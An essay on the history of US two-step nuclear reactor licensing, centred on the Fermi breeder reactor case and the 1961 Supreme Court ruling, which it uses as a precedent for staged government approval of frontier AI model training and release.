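# Two-step nuclear reactor licensing as a precedent for staged AI approval

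## Approving reactors and AI models in stages

Under staged approval, a company needs official permission at more than one point while it develops a technology. US law has required this for nuclear power reactors since 1954. Under the original process, a company must get a construction permit before it builds a reactor, and then an operating license before it loads nuclear fuel and starts the plant. A public regulator decides on applications for both, writes detailed safety rules and inspects what companies build. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had this job until January 1975, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had it since.

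A company can apply for a reactor construction permit before its design is complete, so the regulator approves construction based on an incomplete safety case and reviews safety more fully before the plant runs. Since 2023, people working on AI policy have proposed similar staged approval for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available. In the simplest version, a developer would need one approval before training a model and another before releasing it outside the company.

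### The dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a researcher at the University of Aston in Britain, set out the standard version of the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that avoiding a technology's harmful effects requires both knowing about them and being able to change the technology. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify changing it. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow". Writers on technology policy call this the Collingridge dilemma.

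*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's own example of the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people designed and used cars, but it could not have foreseen the problems with air pollution or leaded gasoline. Today the problems are obvious, but change is hard because so many other things have grown up around the car, a condition Collingridge called entrenchment. He thought better forecasting would not help much, since people making decisions about a new technology do not even know the range of possible outcomes. He advised favoring "corrigible" decisions, in which mistakes come to light quickly and are easy to correct.

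Nuclear power was one of Collingridge's main examples of the opposite. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) lists the warning signs he looked for: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialized infrastructure. He applied them to nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. He also described a "hedging circle," in which planners build generously in case demand for energy grows, consumers adjust to the extra supply, and the resulting demand seems to prove the planners right.

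Collingridge (1983), in *Technology in the policy process*, reviewed the history of nuclear power in Britain, the United States and France. He concluded that societies should not develop technologies as inflexible as nuclear power, and that research on the breeder reactor, which is designed to make more fuel than it uses, should stop. This is very different from recommending that regulators license reactors in two steps, because he was criticizing a country's whole commitment to nuclear power, including the fuel plants and the forecasts that supported it.

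The dilemma is narrower for a single plant. When a company applies for a construction permit, changing the design may require little more than new drawings and calculations, but the design is unfinished and there is no plant to test. When the company applies for an operating license, inspectors can examine the plant itself, but a change may mean tearing out concrete and pipe while the owner pays interest on a plant that earns nothing.

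Nuclear power has proved safer than many people expected in the 1970s. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, describes it as the technology in which Collingridge saw his dilemma most strongly, but counts it among the successes of risk management. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 exposed the public to so little radiation that projected deaths are zero. Projected radiation deaths among the public from the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan also round to zero, partly because of an evacuation that itself caused deaths. Chernobyl was far worse. Roughly 35 people died soon after the 1986 accident, and the article cites a projection of about 4,000 later deaths from cancer.

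The article argues that knowledge about reactor accidents was poor but control was unusually good. Serious accidents are rare and follow complicated paths, but engineers could build in several layers of protection, and the danger was concentrated in a fairly small number of plants with technically competent operators. This only partly answers Collingridge. It addresses the fear that nobody could keep reactors safe, but he also worried about the cost of backing out of a large commitment that turned out to be a mistake, and a good accident record does not resolve that concern.

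Croy's more basic objection is that if nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring it either, so a developer advised to pay for corrigibility cannot know how much to buy. Croy answers it by denying that a technology is ever simply unknown or simply fixed. For many technologies, prediction gradually becomes more reliable, and the practical task is to find out how much can be reliably predicted at each point. Staged approval depends on something like this, because a second decision is worth having only if the regulator knows more by then and can still act on it.

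That makes the choice of decision points important, but Collingridge was not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean, as Liebert and Schmidt (2010) note in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*. A licensing law must name a specific act, such as pouring concrete or loading fuel, that a company may not perform without permission.

### The life of a reactor

A reactor project starts with a site. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* (2020) lists what its staff examine there, including the surrounding population, earthquake risk, weather, geology and water. A company can apply for an early site permit to settle many of these questions before it chooses a reactor. It may also get permission to start some preparatory work before it has a construction permit, provided the work doesn't affect nuclear safety. If it never gets the construction permit, it has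 to restore the land.

Design begins before the company applies for a construction permit and, in the two-step process, continues long after. The application includes a preliminary safety analysis report, which describes the proposed plant and analyzes hypothetical accidents. NRC staff and an independent group of advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, review the report, and there is a public hearing. The company can build once it has the permit. According to the NRC's *Pre-application Process* (2025), no part of the design is final at this point unless the applicant requests it, and engineers may keep changing the design during construction. The company describes the plant as built in a final safety analysis report, which supports its application for an operating license.

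Building a reactor takes years and carries the ordinary dangers of heavy construction, but almost no radiation hazard, because the reactor has no fuel in it. Fresh uranium fuel is only weakly radioactive, and workers can handle it with modest precautions. The company needs its second permission before it can load the fuel into the reactor.

The serious hazard begins slightly later, at initial criticality, when operators start a self-sustaining chain reaction. Splitting uranium atoms produces intensely radioactive fragments, including forms of iodine and cesium that can spread through air and food if they escape. These fragments keep producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so a shut-down reactor can still melt its fuel if it loses cooling.

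The amount of this material in the fuel depends on how long the reactor has run and at what power, so operators begin with tests at very low power, typically no more than about 5 percent of the maximum. They then raise power in steps over weeks or months, checking at each level that the plant behaves as the analysis predicted. A fault during the first tests is far less dangerous than the same fault after a year at full power. After testing, the plant operates commercially, usually for decades, and the NRC keeps inspecting it throughout.

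Some evidence comes only from running a reactor. According to *Nuclear Reactor Licensing 101* (Lutz and White, 2024), a company whose safety features are new and hard to prove by analysis alone can build a prototype, similar to the commercial design in size and features, to test them. The NRC may impose extra conditions on the prototype's location, equipment or operation to protect workers and the public during the tests.

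Two sets of federal rules govern when a company must seek permission:

- **The two-step process** is in Part 50 of the NRC's regulations. It consists of the construction permit and the later operating license, and every US power reactor running in 2020 had come through it. The legal test is less strict at the first step than at the second.
- **The combined license** dates from 1989 and is in Part 52. One license, issued before construction, covers both building and operating. The applicant has to supply nearly everything up front that an operating license would require. Before the company may load fuel, the NRC must still find that the plant has passed a list of inspections and tests fixed in the license.

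### The life of a frontier model

To develop a frontier model, developers first buy or rent specialized chips by the tens of thousands or more, housed in data centers that need large supplies of electricity. They commit the money months or years ahead, usually for a series of models. While they wait for computing capacity, researchers gather training data and run small experiments. These experiments let them forecast fairly well how a larger model will score on its basic training task, but they can predict its particular abilities much less accurately.

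The training run comes next, starting with pre-training. A model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. In pre-training, software feeds the model enormous quantities of text and often images, has it predict missing or upcoming pieces, and adjusts the weights slightly after each error. This takes weeks or months. Engineers periodically save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and can test any of them before the run ends.

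A newly pre-trained model contains a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use. Developers then post-train it to follow instructions, using examples of good answers, ratings from people or other models, and practice problems with answers a computer can check, such as problems in mathematics and programming. Post-training shapes the model's behavior, including which requests it refuses. It can also make the model considerably more capable, particularly at long tasks that involve using software tools. Developers may post-train the same pre-trained model several times to make several products.

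Evaluations test what a model can do or how it behaves. They happen throughout development but cluster toward the end of post-training. By then, staff may already be using the model. Internal use often starts before release, and the model may write the company's code or run its experiments, sometimes with access to valuable systems. A developer can also use a model internally without ever releasing it.

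Many developers keep a model's weights on their own computers and release it through an app or a programming interface, often to a small group of testers first. They can then watch for misuse, change the model or withdraw it. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, and after that no one can recall every copy. Development usually continues after release. A developer may retrain a model, connect it to new tools or change the standing instructions that guide its answers, sometimes without changing its name.

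As soon as a checkpoint works well enough to be useful, the model can produce harmful output and a thief could copy its weights. Internal use lets the model act on the company's own systems. Release extends access to customers or to everyone.

### Where permission could fall

The table shows the two sequences side by side in chronological order. Stages in the same row come at similar points in their projects but are not necessarily equally dangerous. The last column lists points where a law could require permission, whether or not any law does.

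| Reactor stage | Permission in US law | Frontier model stage | Possible permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a site | Early site permit (optional) | Securing chips and data centers | Approval of large computing facilities |
| Design before construction | Construction permit or combined license | Small experiments and planning | Approval before pre-training |
| Construction | Inspections under the permit or license | Pre-training and post-training | Interim review at a checkpoint or between the two |
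| Fuel loading and low-power tests | Operating license, or a finding that the plant passed the combined license's tests | Internal use | Approval before internal use |
| Rise to full power | Limits and tests set in the license | Release, often to a small group first | Approval before release, or before each widening of access |
| Operation and modification | License amendments for some changes | Later updates | New approval for major updates |

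An interim review is a check at a set point between the first and last approvals, before some feature becomes hard to change. The simplest AI scheme would require permission before pre-training and again before release, with no interim review. A developer could then finish the model and use it internally with only the first approval.

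## Congress creates two steps and the Supreme Court upholds them, 1954–1961

The two permissions date from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which President Dwight Eisenhower signed on August 30. Until then the federal government had a monopoly on reactors and their fuel. *The United States' Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1985) credits the Act with creating a private nuclear power industry. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) now had to encourage companies to build reactors and also protect the public from them. It handled the first contested license with both duties in mind.

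### What the Act required

Section 185 of the Act, now the first part of *42 USC 2235*, sets the order of the licensing steps. The construction permit includes a deadline for finishing the plant. Once the plant is complete, the company updates its application. The AEC "shall thereupon issue a license" if it finds that the plant matches the application and will operate within the law, and if nobody has shown good cause for refusing. For all other purposes of the Act, a construction permit counts as a license.

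Under Section 182, an application to operate a reactor must contain enough information for the AEC to find that operation will provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public." Neither section states what the AEC must find about safety before it allows construction.

While the bill was still in Congress, industry witnesses complained to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the group of senators and representatives that oversaw the AEC, that under this arrangement a company could spend large sums on a reactor and then have no right to run it. They called this unfair and predicted that it would deter investors. Justice William Brennan noted in the majority opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961) that one of the witnesses spoke for the predecessors of the Power Reactor Development Company (PRDC), whose reactor became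 the test case. Congress left the wording unchanged, and the industry failed again when it asked for a change in 1955.

Senator Hubert Humphrey had the opposite worry. He said that if a company had already invested heavily on the basis of a permit, there would be "considerable pressure, and justifiably so," to grant the license as well. In July 1954 he proposed an amendment that would have barred the AEC from issuing a construction permit until it had completed the section 182 procedures for a license. Senator Bourke Hickenlooper, who was managing the bill, assured him that a permit and a license were equivalent and that the revised section 182 applied directly to construction permits. Humphrey then withdrew the amendment. But he had asked about hearings and judicial review at the same time, so it was unclear whether Hickenlooper's "yes" referred to the safety standard or only to procedure.

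The AEC filled the gap with a regulation, section 50.35, which it later rewrote. The regulation let a company get a provisional permit before it could supply all the technical information. To grant the permit, the AEC needed enough information for "reasonable assurance" that a reactor "of the general type proposed" could operate at the site without undue risk to the public, and it had to be satisfied that the company would supply the rest later. Before the plant could operate, the AEC had to find reasonable assurance again, this time about the final design.

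### A permit for the Fermi reactor

The Power Reactor Development Company (PRDC) applied in January 1956 to build a reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, on the shore of Lake Erie. Detroit was about 30 miles away, and roughly two million people lived within that distance of the site. The company was a group of utilities and equipment manufacturers led by Walker Cisler, the president of Detroit Edison, and it planned to name the plant after the physicist Enrico Fermi.

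The design was a fast breeder. Ordinary reactors use a material such as water to slow the neutrons that split uranium atoms. A fast breeder does not slow them, which allows it to make extra fuel by turning ordinary uranium into plutonium. Liquid sodium carries away the heat very well, but it can burn or explode if it touches air or water.

*Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) describes how little experience the designers had. Much of it came from EBR-I, a small experimental breeder in Idaho. In some conditions its chain reaction sped up as the core grew hotter, whereas a safe reactor's should slow down. During a deliberately risky test in November 1955, an operator used the slower of two shutdown methods and part of the core melted, in an event that lasted about two seconds. The AEC was planning a larger experimental breeder, EBR-II, but did not expect it to run until 1959, too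 late to serve as a prototype for PRDC's reactor.

In a letter of June 6, 1956, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards said it knew of no facts or calculations that showed the PRDC reactor to be unsafe for the site. But it found "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that the plant could run there without endangering the public. It also doubted that the necessary experiments would be finished before the planned opening in 1959 or 1960. Members wanted to know what had made EBR-I unstable, and whether melted fuel could collect into a mass that restarted the chain reaction and broke open the containment building.

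Brennan later called this report "at best noncommittal" about the reactor's probable safety. That fairly describes the committee's view of the eventual plant, but the committee was clear that the existing evidence was not enough.

Harvey Brooks, the Harvard physicist who led the subcommittee on fast reactors, was one of the more optimistic members. He expected experiments to resolve the known problems. But he worried about the lack of a prototype, because new technologies always brought surprises that nobody had thought to test for. He wrote that many of these were matters of "apparently trivial detail" that could still seriously affect safety.

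The AEC's staff agreed that the information was incomplete, but they thought the problems could be solved in time. By then PRDC had promised to carry out many of the experiments the committee wanted. On August 1 the commissioners voted three to one for a permit, and the AEC issued it three days later. The permit required a complete final safety report before the plant could operate. Commissioner Harold Vance conceded that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied that a project had met reasonable safety requirements. But he argued that waiting might delay a very important program and that the chances of solving the problems were very good. Thomas Murray voted no after he learned that the advisory committee's view had not changed.

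Some of the pressure on the AEC to favor the project came before construction began and had little to do with money spent on building the plant. On June 28, with the application still under review, AEC chairman Lewis Strauss told a House subcommittee that he would attend the groundbreaking on August 8 and that PRDC had already spent $8 million. Democrats in Congress wanted the government to build reactors itself, while Strauss was defending a policy of leaving the work to private companies. According to Mazuzan and Walker, the AEC then tried to keep the advisory committee's letter confidential, although its staff had given PRDC a copy, and released it only in October.

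### The staff memo and its interim reviews

A staff memo in the Atomic Energy Commission's files describes the trouble with such permits more frankly than the agency did in public. The surviving copy has no legible date or author, but the memo appears to cite the PRDC permit as an existing example, which would place it after August 1956.

According to the memo, a construction permit had two purposes:

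- **Assurance for the sponsor.** The AEC had looked at the company's plans, as far as they went, and found nothing that would rule out a license. The company also knew that the government, which controlled the supply, would make fuel available if it got the license. This reduced the risk of spending large sums on a plant that could not qualify.
- **Protection for the public.** The AEC reviewed the plans before the company had spent the money. This reduced the risk that the agency would later license a doubtful project under pressure from someone who had "spent a great deal of money" on it.

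The two purposes were compatible as long as the AEC completed its safety review before issuing the permit. The review stopped bad designs before construction and let companies with sound ones build with confidence. But sponsors of the new reactors wanted some official assurance, partly for their financing, before the information for a full review existed. The AEC therefore began issuing permits on condition that the remaining information would follow.

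Under a conditional permit, the two purposes conflicted. Anything that made the company more confident of getting a license despite the open questions made the public less confident that the AEC would refuse one if the answers turned out badly. The AEC officially resolved this by denying that the permit gave the company any such assurance. It held that safety came first, that the sponsors were responsible business people who understood the conditions, and that a company that went ahead was choosing to gamble.

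The memo's author saw no flaw in this reasoning but did not expect everyone to accept it. Some of the public would doubt, in good faith, that the AEC could refuse a license to a company that had spent so much. The Commission's members, and perhaps its policies, might also change before the plant was finished. People with such doubts would fight the construction permit, since that was their first chance to object.

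The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) memo proposed writing interim reviews into the permit. Each review would take place before the sponsor committed money to a feature of questionable safety that would be largely impossible to correct once built. If the feature still had a problem serious enough to prevent a license, the AEC would suspend the permit or stop spending on that part of the project until the sponsor solved the problem. Very doubtful projects could also have periodic reviews to catch unforeseen problems. The AEC would decide on the site at the start, for a reactor of the general type proposed.

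Under existing permits, a company could finish the whole plant before it submitted the missing information. The author argued that interim reviews would protect the public from a completed plant with doubtful features and would limit the sponsor's losses, since a suspended permit, though unwelcome, was better than a refusal after the plant was built. Staff could also stop trying to judge questions at the outset without data, which the author described as frequently fruitless.

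The memo acknowledged several drawbacks. Staff would usually find it hard to choose the right features to review, or the right times during construction to review them. If each review required a formal finding that the public could protest, opponents could use it to delay a project at great cost to the sponsor. Sponsors might object that the permit would be worth even less to them. Some members of the public would remain unsatisfied because a company could still spend substantial sums before anyone had determined that its project was safe.

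The first and most basic difficulty is that a review is only useful if someone has already noticed that the feature is doubtful. The periodic reviews were meant to deal with this, but they were not tied to the point at which a mistake became permanent. The author had not worked out the details and wanted to try the idea on several existing projects first.

### The unions' challenge

On August 31, 1956, three unions with many members around Detroit and Toledo, representing auto workers, electrical workers and paper workers, petitioned the AEC to suspend the PRDC permit and hold a hearing. One of their grounds was the reactor's safety. Mazuzan and Walker write that the unions also favored publicly owned power and that Democratic politicians had encouraged them to act in an election year. The unions did not oppose nuclear power, and the auto workers' president, Walter Reuther, said he would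 support the plant if it proved safe.

The AEC granted the hearing but refused to suspend the permit. Seventeen witnesses testified between January and August 1957 in the first public examination of a reactor's safety. Hans Bethe, a physicist advising PRDC, said that small controlled changes in power at low levels would reveal any instability well before it became dangerous. Manson Benedict of the advisory committee accepted the principle, but he wanted the AEC to find the cause of the trouble in EBR-I and show that the test worked on other fast reactors before anyone tried it at Lagoona Beach. Four committee members testified that they stood by their 1956 letter but said the experiments were making progress.

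Midway through the hearing, the AEC announced a contract to give PRDC up to $4.45 million in research and other help. Benjamin Sigal, the unions' lawyer, called the agency's double role "an invitation to schizophrenia." Construction continued while the commissioners considered the case. They upheld the permit in December 1958 and, after the unions objected, upheld it again in May 1959. Of the commissioners who took part in these decisions, only Vance had been on the commission at the time of the original vote.

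The December order required PRDC to report every three months on its safety research. The AEC also kept the power to reopen the case before licensing operation. These terms slightly resembled the interim reviews in the staff memo, but PRDC did not have to wait for a favorable result before building any part of the reactor.

In the final decision, the commissioners found reasonable assurance of safety "for the purposes of this provisional construction permit," but they would require greater assurance before operation. They acknowledged that nobody had yet positively established that a fast breeder of this type and size could run without a credible possibility of a significant release of radioactive material.

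The unions went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled for them two to one in June 1960. Judge Henry Edgerton's majority opinion in *International Union of Electrical, Radio and Machine Workers v. United States* (Edgerton, 1960) held that the AEC had to make the same safety finding before construction as before operation. Edgerton relied on Hickenlooper's assurance to Humphrey and on a committee report on the bill, which said that section 185 "requires the issuance of a license" if a company builds according to its permit. He reasoned that if the second step was close to automatic, the AEC had to make the full safety decision at the first and could not rely on a prediction that research would eventually settle the question.

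Edgerton also raised Humphrey's practical point. PRDC estimated that the project would cost about $44 million, and the AEC expected it to cost more. With so much money at stake, Edgerton wrote, the pressure to allow operation without adequate assurance "will be great and may be irresistible." As a second ground, he argued that Congress could not have intended the AEC to put a reactor near so many people without "compelling reasons."

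Judge Warren Burger, later the chief justice, dissented. He wrote that an unfinished plant endangered nobody and that a technology with so many unknowns had to advance step by step. He admitted that in a mature commercial field, such as broadcasting, a large investment might subtly influence a licensing decision. But he could not believe that AEC commissioners would approve a dangerous reactor to save $40 million or $50 million for large companies that knew they were gambling. If the reactor failed the safety test, PRDC would own a "white elephant." His argument rested mostly on his confidence in the commissioners. Edgerton had little more evidence that they would give way, because the AEC had never had to decide whether to license a finished private reactor over serious safety objections.

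### The Supreme Court's answer

The appeals court had ordered construction to stop within 15 days, but PRDC won a stay and kept building. The government appealed because the ruling threatened more than one plant. The AEC had issued provisional permits for nine developmental power reactors in the same way.

On June 12, 1961, the Supreme Court reversed the ruling by seven votes to two. Everyone agreed that the AEC had to make some finding about safe operation before construction and a definitive one before the plant ran. The Court had to decide whether the AEC had to be as sure of safety the first time as the second.

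Brennan began with the AEC's regulation, under which the first finding rested on incomplete information and concerned only a "general type" of reactor. That finding could hardly require as much certainty as one about the final design. He thought the AEC had good reason for the difference, because reactors were "fast-developing and fast-changing" and engineers might solve during construction a problem that had looked insuperable beforehand. If the AEC had insisted on complete evidence at the start, it would have been judging a design likely to be out of date by the time the plant opened.

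He read the history of the Act differently from Edgerton. He wrote that the committee report's statement that a license must be granted after construction was probably inadvertent. Industry witnesses had complained about the bill because a license might not be granted, and section 185 lists several conditions that a finished plant still has to meet. He took Humphrey's exchange with Hickenlooper to concern notice, hearings and court review, not the safety standard. He also dismissed the appeals court's rule about sites near cities, which appeared nowhere in the Act.

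Brennan also argued, less convincingly, that Congress had approved the two-step procedure, since the Joint Committee had heard about it many times and had never suggested changing it. Senator Clinton Anderson, who had led the committee in 1956, had already protested when the government's lawyers made the same point. According to Mazuzan and Walker, he told them that the committee had held back its criticism only because the case was in court.

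The unions mainly feared that the AEC would be unable to ignore PRDC's investment when deciding whether to let the plant operate. Brennan answered that PRDC was building at its own risk and that "all its funds may go for naught." The government and the company both conceded that the AEC had no authority to consider the investment. The advisory committee would have to report publicly on the finished plant, and the unions could demand a hearing and then go to court. Even with a license, PRDC could reach full power only through several gradual increases, with a public hearing at each and no further increase until the AEC was satisfied. The Court refused to assume that the AEC would exceed its powers or that these safeguards would fail.

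This is a strong answer to the claim that the AEC was legally bound to license the plant, but it does less to show that the agency would be impartial. A rule against considering the investment keeps it out of the written reasons for a decision. But reasonable assurance is a matter of degree, and officials who dread wasting a plant could accept slightly weaker evidence without mentioning money. The courts could not easily correct such a decision. Archibald Cox, who argued the government's case, had written to Anderson that the Act gave judges no power to second-guess the AEC on safety, so the agency could make mistakes "which no one else can correct." The gradual increases in power would limit the danger from a bad decision, but they came after the money was spent, whereas the interim reviews in the staff memo would have come before.

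Justice William Douglas dissented, joined by Justice Hugo Black. Like Edgerton, he reasoned that if section 185 required the AEC to license a properly finished plant, the AEC had to make its safety finding at the permit stage "or not at all." The AEC had left the question to later research, which Douglas thought was too late. Once a company had invested millions, he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant." The company would want to rescue its money, and officials would want to protect their reputations, since "no agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'" Douglas accepted that Congress could have chosen a system with this weakness, but he did not believe it had. He called the majority's interpretation "a light-hearted approach" to what he considered the most dangerous process people had ever conceived.

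Brennan had the better reading of section 185, because its conditions for a license would have little purpose if approval were automatic. Douglas's point about momentum is a prediction about how officials behave, so it does not depend on how the section is read. The justices had no record of finished plants to check that prediction against.

### The accident of 1966

The AEC gave the Fermi plant an operating license in 1963, and operators started its first chain reaction that August. They kept the reactor at very low power for more than two years. On October 5, 1966, while they were raising power, a piece of zirconium plate that had come loose in the bottom of the reactor vessel blocked the flow of sodium to part of the core. Fuel in two assemblies partly melted. Radiation alarms went off and the operators shut the reactor down. Nobody was hurt, and there was no abnormal release of radioactivity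 outside the plant.

Repairs took almost four years. The reactor restarted in 1970 but produced little electricity, and it closed in 1972 after the AEC refused to extend its license.

The accident gave some support to the advisory committee's caution. Fuel melted, and the immediate cause was the kind of small mechanical detail that Brooks had warned about in 1956. A prototype at a remote site might have exposed the problem, but only if it had the same plates. PRDC had added them late in the project as a safety measure, to stop melted fuel from collecting at the bottom of the vessel.

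The accident is a much weaker argument against the Supreme Court's ruling. The Court had allowed the AEC to postpone its full safety finding until the plant was complete, and by 1966 the agency had made that finding and licensed the reactor. The AEC had therefore missed the fault in its second, stricter review. The unions' rule would have required equally strong evidence in 1956, and that requirement might well have prevented the plant or moved it somewhere else. But the faulty part was not yet in the design, so reviewers in 1956 could not have found the fault.

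The mild outcome does not prove the Court right either. It was mild partly because power was being raised gradually, as Brennan had described, so the reactor was still running far below its full output and had built up relatively little radioactive material. That supports testing in steps after a license is issued, whichever rule governs the construction permit.

The plant's history also doesn't settle the argument about momentum. The AEC would have granted the 1963 license whether it was convinced by the new evidence or was unwilling to refuse a finished plant. Its 1972 refusal was a much easier decision than turning away a new plant, because the reactor had already run and had little commercial future. Better evidence on Douglas's prediction came in the 1980s, when regulators faced finished plants with serious unresolved problems.

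## What the construction permit settled and what it left for later, 1962–1979

After the Fermi ruling, the AEC could keep approving construction before the safety evidence was complete, and it soon did so for many more reactors, most of them much larger. By the end of 1977, 66 US power reactors had operating licenses and another 77 were under construction, according to *Nuclear Powerplant Licensing* (Staats, 1978), a report to Congress by its auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO).

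### The construction permit

Section 50.35 of the regulations, which had taken roughly its present form by 1970, lists what the regulator must find before it issues a permit on incomplete information. In the current text, which FindLaw reproduces, there are four findings:

1. The applicant has described the proposed design, including the main engineering criteria, and has identified the major features that protect the public.
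2. The applicant will supply the missing information in the final safety analysis report, and that information "can reasonably be left for later consideration."
3. If any safety feature still needs research and development, the applicant has said so, and there will be a research program reasonably designed to answer the open safety questions.
4. There is reasonable assurance that those questions will have satisfactory answers by the latest date for finishing construction, and that the company can build and run the plant at the proposed site without undue risk to the public.

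These findings settle whether the site suits a reactor of the proposed kind but leave the detailed design open. For unproven safety features, they rely on a prediction that research will succeed before the plant is finished. If the company misses the completion date in its permit, the permit expires unless the regulator extends it for good cause.

The permit approves particular design features only if the company asks. A company that doesn't ask can still change its design, but it risks having the regulator reject a feature after workers have installed it. The regulator may require regular progress reports on safety research, much as the AEC had done with the Fermi project.

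Applicants present their evidence in a preliminary safety analysis report. The Regulatory Review Panel, whose seven members mostly worked in the nuclear industry, advised the AEC on what evidence to ask for. Its *Report to the Atomic Energy Commission* (1965) defined the basic question as whether a company could build and run a reactor of a particular type and power at a particular site without undue hazard to the public. To answer it, the panel wanted descriptions of the reactor and the site, design criteria for the containment building and other safety systems, and an analysis of accidents, including a very severe one that did not have to be credible. Even the fastest permits were taking about a year, and the panel wanted to cut that to six months, partly by leaving out details irrelevant to public safety.

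After the staff and the advisory committee reviewed the application, a three-member licensing board, including two technical experts, held the public hearing. McGowan (1974) recounted in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Atomic Energy Commission*, an opinion for the federal appeals court in Washington, that Congress had required hearings at both steps in 1957. In 1962 it kept the automatic hearing only for construction permits. The Joint Committee called this stage "the critical point in reactor licensing" because the AEC judged the site then. An operating license now needed a hearing only if someone with an interest in the case asked for one. The public was therefore guaranteed a hearing only when the least evidence was available, although the company had not yet spent most of its money at that point.

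Licensing boards did not repeat the technical review. On undisputed matters, they checked whether the record and the staff's work were good enough to support the staff's conclusions.

A dispute over the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey showed how unclear the required level of detail was for a construction permit. According to *Containing the Atom* (Walker 1992), the licensing board granted a permit in December 1964 but decided that the utility had not shown the plant could run safely at its full design power, and gave it six months to supply more evidence. The AEC's staff objected that they had never required some of this information at the permit stage, and some of it at any stage. The commissioners let the ruling stand but agreed with the staff that an applicant did not have to supply a complete design.

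The staff then drafted general design criteria and had 27 by November 1965. One early version required important structures and equipment to keep working through the worst earthquakes, floods and winds expected at the site. The criteria specified what companies had to achieve but not how, and some members of the advisory committee thought they were little more than platitudes. Even so, the documents supporting a construction permit grew from 3 volumes in 1966 to almost 18 in 1974, at 300 to 400 pages a volume, according to Staats. The permit review was becoming much heavier, but the final design still came later.

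### The operating license

Boston Edison first filed the final safety analysis report for its Pilgrim plant in Plymouth, Massachusetts, in January 1970, 17 months after the AEC issued the construction permit. The initial version ran to five volumes. The staff and the advisory committee each reviewed it and asked for more information. More than a year passed before the AEC invited the public to request a hearing.

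eCFR's *Issuance of operating license*, the government's online text of section 50.57, gives the findings that the regulator must make:

- The company has substantially completed construction, and the plant matches the permit and the application.
- The plant will operate as the application describes and within the law.
- There is reasonable assurance that operation will not endanger the public and that the company will follow the regulations.
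- The company is technically and financially qualified, although the current rule exempts electric utilities from the financial test.
- The company has met the rules on insurance against accidents, and the license will not harm national security or public health and safety.

As in the Fermi case, reasonable assurance at this step has to cover the final design. Construction only has to be "substantially" complete. The license can list unfinished items and limit operation to protect the public until the company finishes them. Before a contested hearing is over, a company can also ask the board for a license to test the reactor at no more than 1 percent of full power, and then for permission to operate at higher levels short of full power. If an opponent objects, the board must first rule on the disputed points relevant to the requested activity, so a dispute about full-power operation need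 not delay the first tests.

The Sierra Club and the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a group formed in 1969 to oppose the misuse of technology, asked for a hearing on Pilgrim. The UCS raised 31 safety objections and dropped three of them. Of the other 28, the board accepted one for hearing, rejected 17 as irrelevant, too general or plainly without merit, and classed the remaining ten as challenges to the AEC's own rules, chiefly those on emergency core cooling.

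### One question left open: emergency core cooling

An emergency core cooling system pumps in replacement water if a large pipe breaks and a reactor loses its coolant. Until the mid-1960s, reactor experts were confident that the containment building would hold the radioactive material even if this system failed and the fuel melted. They became less sure as reactors got larger, because molten fuel in a large plant might melt through the concrete floor or set off a steam explosion that burst the building.

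In the summer of 1966, the advisory committee was considering construction permits for a third reactor at Dresden in Illinois and a second at Indian Point in New York. Neither manufacturer could promise to contain a melted core. General Electric agreed to add another system for flooding the core at Dresden. Westinghouse offered a water-cooled "core catcher" to sit beneath the reactor vessel at Indian Point, but did not regard it as proven. The committee endorsed both plants with improved emergency cooling. It also drafted a letter calling for more reliable cooling systems and for designs that could withstand a melted core if the cooling failed, both to be well developed within two years. The AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, worried about the effect on the industry and persuaded the committee to hold the letter back until a task force had studied the problem.

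The committee had taken a similar approach the year before, when it worried that the steel vessel around a reactor's core might rupture. It approved the plant it was reviewing and raised the concern separately for future plants. This worked fairly well, in that by 1968 most members were satisfied that manufacturers were making and inspecting vessels much better, though they saw less progress on designs that could survive a rupture.

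Research on emergency cooling went badly. The AEC's main experiment was the Loss-of-Fluid Test, a small reactor in Idaho in which researchers would deliberately cause a loss of coolant. In 1964 the AEC expected the main test by the winter of 1968, but by early 1970 it was predicting late 1974. Walker blames the delay on poor management by the contractor, a 1967 redesign to concentrate on emergency cooling, stricter construction standards and tight budgets. The AEC was also moving money to breeder reactors, and its annual spending on safety research for ordinary reactors fell from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971.

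Federal budget officials asked why the AEC needed more safety research when it was already approving so many reactors. The AEC answered that construction permits were not licenses to operate, and that it had to resolve or better understand many safety issues before it could license a large number of the plants. This was legally correct, but companies were building plants faster than researchers were resolving these issues.

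In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four small tests. They heated a model core electrically, let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. About 90 percent of the emergency water ran out through the same break without reaching the core. The model was a poor copy of a power reactor. Its core was 9 inches long instead of 144, and it had one cooling loop where a commercial plant had two to four, so the water had fewer routes to the core. But nobody had expected the result, and it cast doubt on the calculations that engineers used for real plants.

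Tests at Oak Ridge National Laboratory raised doubts about the cladding, the metal tubes that hold the fuel. The tubes could swell much more than industry experiments had suggested and block the flow of water. They could also turn brittle well below 2,700°F, the temperature that manufacturers considered safe. Members of the AEC's staff began to doubt that they could testify "with reasonable assurance," the legal test for a license, that emergency cooling was adequate at several plants under review.

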